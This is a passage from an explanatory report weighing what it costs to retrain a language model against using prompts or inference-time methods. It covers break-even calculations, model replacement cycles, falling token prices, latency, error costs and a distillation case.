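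Alternatives also have a one-off cost, since somebody has to write and test the prompt or choose a scorer. Strictly, *F* is the difference between that cost and the one-off cost of retraining. GEPA's search for a better prompt took thousands of trials, so *F* may be smaller than it seems.

### Replacing the base model

The break-even formula assumes that the team keeps its tuned model long enough to reach the required number of requests. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on 22 September 2026, and by 17 November it had reached version 6.2. *GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists version 6.2 at the same price as version 6.1. If OpenAI had allowed fine-tuning, a team that wanted every improvement would have had to retrain twice in those eight weeks.

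If a team replaces its model every six months and spends $5,000 on retraining each time, it has to recover that cost within six months. At Sol's full price for a 2,000-token prompt, that takes about 6,900 requests a day. With the reuse discount, it takes about 137,000.

A prompt is easier to carry over to a new model, though it may not work as well there. Both approaches need regression testing, which means repeating old tests to check that a change hasn't broken anything. Retraining usually needs a wider set of tests because it can affect abilities unrelated to the training data. A team with an open-weight model can postpone this work by keeping its tuned version, since nobody can withdraw the weights, but it then misses any improvements in newer models.

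### Falling prices

New models also make the alternatives cheaper. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, reports that the two models cost at most half as much as their predecessors. For a customer who kept the same prompt, switching at least doubled the break-even point for retraining.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026), working for the research group Epoch AI, estimate that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The cost fell by 66 per cent a quarter when a score was first reached and by 32 per cent a quarter two years later. In January 2025, a score of 75 per cent on a doctoral-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

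If the extra cost of an alternative fell at 47 per cent a quarter, retraining might never break even. Suppose a team handles the same number of requests every quarter, and retraining saves it an amount *S* in the first. Later savings shrink along with the price, so the total can never exceed

$$S\left(1+0.53+0.53^2+\cdots\right)=\frac{S}{0.47}\approx 2.1\,S$$

To recover $5,000, the team must save at least $2,350 in the first quarter. With Sol's full-price prompt, that takes about 6,500 requests a day. With fewer requests, the team would never recover the cost.

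Earlier estimates of the fall in prices, cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025), range from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compared 21,024 posted prices and found that the price of the same model fell by only about 10 per cent a year, while the quality-adjusted price fell by about 52 per cent. At that rate, the team in the example would need about 2,300 requests a day to recover its $5,000. Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models used more tokens as each token became cheaper.

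The results can differ because customers buy in different ways. A team with a fixed, fairly easy task can keep switching to the cheapest model that still does it, and its costs may fall at roughly Epoch AI's rate. A team that always buys the newest reasoning model may save nothing. Waiting instead of retraining therefore makes most sense for routine tasks that cheap models already do nearly well enough. Roodman and Bye caution that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what customers pay.

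### Delays and mistakes

The formula has no term for time. Best-of-8 needn't take eight times as long as a single answer, because a provider can generate the answers in parallel, but the user still waits for the slowest answer and for the scorer. GenARM runs a second model at every token. A LoRA adapter adds no delay once the team has merged it into the weights, though Hu and colleagues note that merged adapters make it harder to batch requests for different tasks.

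If forgetting causes one extra error in every 500 requests, and each error takes $2 of staff time to correct, it adds $0.004 per request to *h*. That cancels the saving from dropping a full-price 2,000-token prompt on Sol. If retraining instead prevents one error in every 500 requests, the saving doubles and the break-even point falls from 1.25 million requests to 625,000. A small difference in accuracy can therefore outweigh the difference in token prices, so a team should measure accuracy on its own requests before comparing prices.

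### When a small tuned model is cheaper

Retraining can be cheaper when volume is high and prompts are long. Suppose a company sorts 500,000 documents a day. Each document has 500 tokens and needs a 100-token answer, and the instructions and examples add 10,000 tokens to each prompt. On Sol, with the instructions at the reuse price, each document costs $0.003. A small model trained for the task could do without the instructions, and if it cost the same per token as Luna, each document would cost $0.0001. Even with *F* at $50,000, the company would break even in about five weeks.

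The company should also compare the tuned model with a cheap untuned one, because most of the saving in the first comparison came from using a smaller model rather than from training it. Luna with the full instructions would cost $0.0002 per document at the reuse price. If Luna is accurate enough without tuning, the tuned model saves only $0.0001 per document and takes almost three years to recover $50,000.

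Training is worth more when the small model can't do the task from instructions. In Together AI's *Distilling Kimi-K3.1-Pro into Qwen3.8-27B*, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model answered in Thai when asked for Lao. After training on the much larger Kimi model's translations, it reached 93 per cent of Kimi's score in Lao, and the company says the model kept its Thai. A better prompt would plausibly not have been enough here, though Together AI sells this kind of training, and keeping Thai doesn't rule out other losses.

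Strict latency limits favour a small tuned model even at lower volumes, because smaller models usually generate each token faster. A large model that needs several attempts may be too slow, whatever it costs, for a product that has to answer while somebody is speaking or typing.
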